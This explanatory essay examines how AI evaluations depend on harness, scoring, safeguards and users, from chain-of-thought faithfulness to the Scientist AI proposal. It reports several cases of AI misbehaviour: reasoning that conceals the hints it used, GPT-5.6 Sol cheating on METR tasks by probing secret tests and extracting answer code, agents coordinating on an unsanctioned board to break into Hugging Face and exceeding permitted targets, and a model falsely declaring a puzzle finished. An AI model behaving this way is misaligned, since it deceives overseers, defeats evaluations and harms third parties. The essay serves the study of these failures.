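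The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint, and was 79.4 per cent for the stolen answer key but 35.5 per cent for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his standard for acknowledgment was broader. A second way of classifying the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Each percentage therefore depends on the model, the kind of hint and the judge, so no single one measures a model's faithfulness in general. Some of the switches between answers may also have happened by chance, since adding almost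 any text to a question can change a model's choice when it gives two options similar probabilities.

The rate at which the reasoning acknowledges influential hints determines how much a reader can learn when it doesn't mention one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hints determine 20 of every 100 answers, and that the reasoning never mentions a hint that made no difference. If it acknowledges a quarter of the influential hints, 95 answers come with no mention of a hint, and 15 of those still depended on one. A reader who finds no mention can lower her estimate of the chance that a hint determined the answer only from 20 to about 16 per cent. If the reasoning acknowledges 90 per cent of influential hints, she can lower it to about 2 per cent.

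It also matters whether one reads the chain of thought or only the final answer. Young searched for keywords and found apparent acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is large. A customer who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that a developer could find in the chain of thought.

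Written reasoning can be misleading even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if this happens regularly, something other than the arguments is probably determining the answer. Models trained to reason did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

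Reasoning that leaves out some causes can still help people catch misbehaviour. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Its reasoning was far from a complete account of what influenced it, but would still be useful to an inspector looking only for harmful influences. Training can remove this benefit. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Young also cites work by Meek and colleagues in which monitorability, or how well a reader can detect what matters from a model's reasoning, varied sharply between model families.

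### Steps that help without making sense

A chain of thought that misreports what influenced an answer may still have helped the model reach it. It is harder to establish whether it helped because of its meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems that came with both a solution and the steps leading to it. The researchers could check the validity of each step and solution against a formal solver. These models did much better than models trained without the steps, but they sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps.

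Other models in the experiment learned from corrupted traces, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied. They performed about as well as the models trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in training. So an improved score doesn't show that a model's written steps describe a valid method. The steps may still have an effect, since even the irrelevant ones came with a large improvement over training on solutions alone. Commercial language models learn from far more varied text, including much sensible argument, so they may depend more on what their steps mean.

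*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, objects to calling this text "thoughts". It argues that the name has encouraged researchers to assume that correct steps go with correct answers, and to treat the text's length as a measure of the problem's difficulty or the model's effort.

One reply is that if a model can't do a task without writing, it must be using the writing to reach its answer. In the parcel-swapping task, for example, Li and colleagues' networks did well only when they could read back their earlier lines. If someone had changed BCADE to BCAED partway through, every later line would have followed from the altered order. The text in this task is part of the computation, so anyone who checks it line by line is checking the method.

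The reply is right about tasks of this kind, but a network may need the text and still not use it in the way a reader would understand it. Young cites research in which models encoded information in reasoning that looked ordinary. A task can also require only part of the text. For example, an assistant planning a delivery round may need its written list of addresses but invent the reason it gives for starting in the north.

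An evaluator can find out what the answer depends on by editing the written reasoning. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks, so a result for arithmetic is weak evidence about legal advice.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another way writing helps. The numbers inside a network may represent a digit slightly inaccurately. To write the digit, the system has to choose one token, so the next pass starts from an exact 7 instead of something close to it. They argue that this removes small errors before they build up. They base this suggestion on their analysis of error rates and did not test it by changing the text.

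### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used written solutions to four puzzles to draw a conclusion about what reasoning models can do. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

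To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, the total is 2ⁿ − 1, and each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution.

The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more discs their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they also began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues read this as a drop in "reasoning effort" and suggested that the models might be approaching a fundamental barrier. The position paper warns against interpreting length this way. A shorter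 text might mean that a model stopped trying or that it settled early on a wrong method.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the test's design. (According to its acknowledgments, Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.) One objection was that the models had to print every move, and at about ten tokens a move, the list alone soon becomes very long.

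| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a full 13-disc solution, so their failure to print one is not evidence about their reasoning.

Lawsen's other main objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test included such cases and counted them as failures.

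The reply also had mistakes. Its first version assumed that a model would write out the complete list again after every move. That would have used up 64,000 tokens at seven discs, which would have explained why the collapse began near there. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The corrected version puts the ceiling at "12–13" discs, but the table shows that it is 12 at ten tokens a move. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapse before nine discs, well below the ceiling.

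He then argues that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move. In their answer to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, when the list was only about 400 tokens long. With ten discs it came within the first hundred or so of 1,023 moves. Lawsen also claims that models scored zero on the impossible river puzzles because they correctly recognised that there was no solution, but he doesn't show any outputs in which a model did this.

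Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The models had mostly begun to fail River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The criticisms remove the hardest cases from the evidence, but they don't explain why the failures start where they do.

Later tests also found failures far below any token limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and usually looped through legal moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disc puzzle, then generated another 40 moves and a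 statement that it had finished.

The number of moves in a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of how hard the solution is to find. On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats, but it had much more trouble with five pairs and three seats. With four seats, one pair can ferry all the others over, one pair at a time, so the 197 crossings repeat the same pattern.

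### From one transcript to a whole system

A model may know a method and still make mistakes carrying it out. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could also have memorised the program, since writing it is a common textbook exercise.

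Shojaee and colleagues explain why they ruled out tools by comparing their test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher wants to see whether they understand and not just to get the answer. That is a sensible way to test what a model can do alone, but it can't establish what a deployed system will do if its harness lets the model write and run code.

Even for a model working alone, a collapse in accuracy need not mean a collapse in reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli gave models a simple rule for choosing each Hanoi move and relabelled the discs at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, but it followed a curve that they had derived by assuming that small errors in the network add up until they push it to a wrong token. The curve has two adjustable numbers: r, the noise per token, and q, roughly the number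 of wrong directions in which the errors can push. When q is 2, the chance that a list of length c is entirely right simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent for 50 moves, 63 per cent for 100 and 22 per cent for 200. On a graph this drop looks like a sudden breakdown, although the method has not changed.

The curve fitted the results on most of the eight tasks, across two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and worked there only after the researchers made the model follow a fixed procedure. A good fit doesn't prove that accumulated noise is the cause, since other processes could produce a similar curve. But accumulated noise is a plausible alternative to the view that models lose the ability to reason at a certain size of puzzle.

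If small errors are the problem, a system can correct them outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), working at an AI lab owned by Cognizant, did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. Each call gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return one move and the resulting position. The software repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

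Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If p is 0.999, about one vote in a billion goes wrong, so the chance of getting more than a million votes right in a row is about 99.9 per cent. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. Real errors weren't fully independent, and one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system still got it right.

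This result shows that a system can go far beyond the point where a model's own written solution fails. It doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could solve the puzzle alone or find the method itself, because the researchers supplied the strategy and their software kept track of the position and counted the votes.

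## One model in different software, with different safeguards and users

The system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi owed much of its success to software that supplied the strategy and counted the votes. Testing the same model with different software, safeguards or users can show how much a result depends on them. In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported results for leading commercial models under different harnesses, scoring rules and safeguards. Medical researchers had already run trials comparing models working alone with people using the same models.

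### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and how to win. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with human players.

The harness passes the current screen to the model, carries out its moves, and determines what the model can still read on its next turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, it keeps the model's private reasoning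 from one request to the next and replaces older material with a summary when the conversation grows too long (compaction).

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
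| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures ARC Prize puts first, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. The better result also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had given a likely reason for the gap in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3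 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later gave results in the same direction.

Whether extra reasoning helps Astra also depends on the harness. Its scores at different effort levels range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness but differ by barely three points with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores so close to 100 have little room to rise.

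ARC Prize says the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model's performance with the context-management features its developer built for it. Neither gives a score for the model alone. A researcher ranking models from several companies will learn more from the Standard score, while a buyer who plans to use OpenAI's features will learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

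However, a shared harness isn't perfectly neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of models trained differently. But if each company uses its own software, a higher score may reflect better software rather than a better model.

The 99.9 per cent result shows that a system containing Astra can play these games almost perfectly. The lower score may be due to what the harness didn't provide, so it doesn't show that Astra can't play them that well.

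Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerated the improvement from Sol to Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the improvement on that harness was about 55 points instead of 92.

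ARC Prize also tried a third setup in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra built separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It does not conclude that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

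### One set of attempts, three time horizons

Even with the same model and harness, the result can depend on how evaluators count attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

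METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

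An agent's success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solves 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 50 per cent (30 out of 60) if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts.

Each rule for scoring cheating leaves something unknown. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent did the task as instructed, but an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the agent got past the scorer. That rate is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a job with no hidden answer to find, though it may interest someone worried about hacking. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating can distort the sample, because agents may cheat most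 on the tasks they find hardest.

In Sol's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, so its conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one of the three horizons. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

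METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so an employer who gives Sol different instructions may see more or less cheating than METR did.

### Two products with the same weights

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both, so a reader has to check which of them each finding is about.

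The findings on chemical and biological weapons come mainly from Mythos, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the model could do without Fable's protections. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of "CB-2", the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

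| Finding | What Anthropic tested | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The model falls short of CB-2 | Mythos, and an earlier version without refusal safeguards | Both products, provided that Fable's safeguards add no ability |
| The model may reach CB-1 | The same | Fable's users only if they can get past its safeguards |
| No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity | Fable | Fable only |
| Undesirable answers to single harmful requests are somewhat more common than in recent Claude models | Mythos | Less to the claude.ai app, where added instructions improved the answers |

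The finding in the first row transfers from Mythos to Fable because a filter that blocks an answer can't make the model better at biology. The same reasoning lets an over-approximation support a claim that something never happens. A finding of danger, as in the second row, transfers less easily because a model that can help with a known weapon may sit behind a filter that stops nearly every such request. But someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter, which is why Anthropic lists protection against theft among its safeguards.

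Some of the evidence comes from neither product. The card's summary states that all the risk evaluations used the final version of Mythos, but a later passage says that several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic used because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. The helpful-only version is a reasonable stand-in if its knowledge is much the same as the final version's, but Anthropic acknowledges that some faults, such as giving over-optimistic plans, may be more pronounced in it. Descriptions of Mythos's safeguards also vary, with one passage saying it has "no safeguards" and others saying it has more permissive ones.

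Tests of Mythos also don't show how Fable's safeguards hinder ordinary users. A filter may intervene when a biology student asks Fable a harmless question. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions than before. According to the card, Fable's cyber safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

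A product can contain more than one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the version released in June, passed certain requests to a less capable model. A score for Fable 5's main model on such requests would describe answers that customers didn't receive.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. So how much the model helps depends partly on the user. A large trial at Oxford measured this for ordinary people with medical questions.

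For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant read a scenario as though it had happened to them at home, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

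The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

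The conversations show where the information was lost. The figures below are the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 points, occurred before the models had mentioned the right condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them, but according to the University of Oxford's summary, users often didn't know what information to provide.

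The second loss came between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A relevant condition came up in at least 65 per cent of conversations, but at most about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

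The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models tested "alone", without users, received complete descriptions that doctors had written, so "model with an ideal patient" might be a fairer name for that system. The comparison still matters to a health service, because its patients won't arrive with such descriptions.

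Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the problem. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions had little to do with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases the model scored above 80 per cent while its users scored below 20. When a language model played the patient instead, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. A test with a simulated user can therefore still miss how real users affect the results.

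These three models are now old, and a newer one might do better by asking more questions. The participants were also acting out a written case rather than describing their own pain. The trial still shows that a high score in tests without users is poor evidence of how patients would fare with a chatbot, though it doesn't establish how they would fare with one released in 2026.

### Doctors with the same tool

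Even people with medical training don't necessarily perform as well with a model as the model does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, an estimated advantage of 16 points over the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

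The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

A later trial changed how physicians and the model worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a custom version of GPT-4 with its own instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. Lin reports that the physician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Physicians scored 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. Lin attributes the gain to the workflow because the model had not changed. But the instructions had changed too, so the trial supports a claim about the redesigned system as a whole more than about any one feature of it.

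The gain was large, but the scores were below the 92 per cent that GPT-4 achieved on its own in the first trial. The two trials used the same cases and scoring method, though comparing results across trials is less reliable than comparing groups within a single trial.

A whole system can therefore do worse than one of its parts. In principle, a physician could always match GPT-4 by copying its answer, but that would be wise only if she knew the model was more reliable on the case in front of her. Combining parts can also help, as when a planner paired with a sound checker solves far more tasks than it does alone. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. No general rule about adding a person would have predicted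 all of these results.

### Many agents at once

Most of the tests described so far involve one agent or one conversation at a time, but a company may run hundreds of agents together. If one agent finds a way around a restriction and shares it, the others have to respond to a kind of message that an agent tested alone never receives. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake in similar circumstances, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

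Combining copies of a model can help, as voting did in the million-step Hanoi system, or hurt, as taking turns did for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Describing the agents as 1,200 separate runs would have left out the board, and testing a single isolated agent, however many times, could not have shown what the agents would do with it.

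When OpenAI launched Astra, it described a new test based on the incident. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. The comparison isolates the difference between the models only if Astra's safeguards were also off.

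A score of zero is also compatible with rare failures that matter in a large group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going out of bounds on a task. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests. If 1,200 such agents each did the task once, independently, the chance that at least one would go out of bounds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If that agent could persuade others to join in, the agents' behaviour would not be independent and this calculation would no longer apply.

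### Where testers and lawmakers draw the line

The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but without affecting live services. A test of the shop's assistant would include the real returns policy and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The evaluator would check whether a customer got the right refund and whether the assistant did what it claimed to have done. The institute also recommends monitoring after launch, because the connected services and the way people use a system can change while the model stays the same.

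The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate rules for models and systems. According to its introductory text, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them and give information to firms that build on them. Suppliers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

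The rules for a system depend largely on its purpose. Software that filters job applications is generally high-risk under the Act and must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A shop's returns assistant built on the same model normally isn't high-risk, though its customers must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. Testing the model can't show which rules apply, because both products use the same weights.

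This division also reflects who can test what. Xia and colleagues observe that a developer's internal evaluations tend to exclude the organisations that deploy its products. The developer may not know the shop's returns policy, and the shop usually can't examine the model's weights.

Liability can also fall on the company that deploys a chatbot. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for itself.

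### Why test a model by itself?

Lin argues that evaluators' unit of analysis should be the deployed system. This is good advice for a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it would be a poor rule to apply to all testing.

The Singapore institute acknowledges that results for systems depend heavily on context and are hard to compare across deployments. If one hospital's assistant outperforms another's, the difference may be due to the model, the search tool, the instructions or the patients. Running several models through the same simple harness removes most of the differences other than the model, which is why ARC Prize plans to keep publishing Standard scores beside those from the Provider Adapter.

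Testing the model once can also save work for everyone who builds on it. Thousands of firms may use the same weights, and few could assemble a panel of virologists. If the developer finds that the model can give dangerous help with a pathogen, every firm knows its product needs some protection against this. If careful testing finds no such ability, firms that add only a customer database and a payment system have little reason to repeat the tests. A firm that adds specialist biology software has much more reason to, since the software might supply what the model lacked.

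Model tests also help locate faults. When a shop's assistant invents a returns policy, an engineer can give the model the correct policy page directly. If it then answers correctly, the search tool is the likely cause. If it still gets the policy wrong, improving the search won't be enough. Model tests can also inform decisions that have to be made before there is a product to test, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

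Testing a model "by itself" still requires a prompt, a sampling method and a harness, and the right choice of each depends on the test's purpose. To rank models, a tester should use the same conditions for all of them. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should give the model the best software she can, because an attacker may do the same. The Provider Adapter's features for Astra were documented options that any developer could use, as TNW notes, so a tester who tried only the Standard harness would have seriously underestimated what customers could get the model to do.

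## Does being only a predictor make a system safe?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a task and tools to act with. Some researchers propose building advanced AI without either, which would only answer questions about what is true or what will happen. They argue that a system that only predicts has no goals, and that a system without goals won't work against anyone. Sceptics used much the same description to deny that language models can plan. In both cases, whether the conclusion holds depends on what the description leaves out.

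### From oracles to Scientist AI

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A "tool AI" is similar in that it shows people options and leaves the choice to them, as route-finding software does. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) pessimistically assume that an oracle has the goal of maximising a reward. If some answer would persuade its keepers to release it, and release would bring the maximum reward, that answer is the oracle's best one, however secure its confinement is otherwise.

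One proposed safeguard is to limit an oracle to a short list of answers, such as yes and no, but it weakens when people combine answers. Two oracles giving five bits each can together produce any of 1,024 messages, one of which might be dangerous even if every five-bit message is harmless. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) considered the oracle approach only moderately promising and thought at best it would probably work for a short time.

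*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system, called Scientist AI, that never acquires goals, whereas the designs above try to contain a system that may have them. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system could suggest experiments for people to carry out to help decide between theories. It could also estimate the risk of an action proposed by an AI agent, so that other software could block the action. It would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

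### What the 2026 paper sets out to prove

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument about one component of this design, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. They call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on those beliefs and data and not on the effects of giving it.

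One requirement is that the training data record claims as statements someone made. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether this is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to imitate people, including their goals. Another requirement is that nothing in training may reward a version of the Predictor, or choose it over another, because of what its answers cause once people use them. A Predictor trained this way is called "disinterested".

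Ordinary code called the scaffold decides what to release. It includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm by too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise that risk above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

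To define R, the paper sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the dangerous share overall is also at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic if C exists. The bound is useful only if C × R is small. They acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly, so they support this with arguments.

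The paper illustrates R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and without it the share could be far larger. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might cause most of the errors. Similarly, the paper's appendix concedes that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary easily without changing its loss.

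The argument covers harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors. The paper gives requirements for converting the data but no finished method, and its accuracy claims hold only in the limit of ample data and computing power.

### Forecasts that change the event

Publishing a prediction can change what happens next. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a fastest-route forecast that becomes wrong when too many drivers follow it. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Economists studied the problem in the 1950s. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it a modern mathematical form in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys the field that has grown since.

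In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a version with simpler numbers than theirs, a run has probability 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.5 and 0.98 otherwise. A forecast of p has an expected log loss of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where q is the true probability of a run.

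| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

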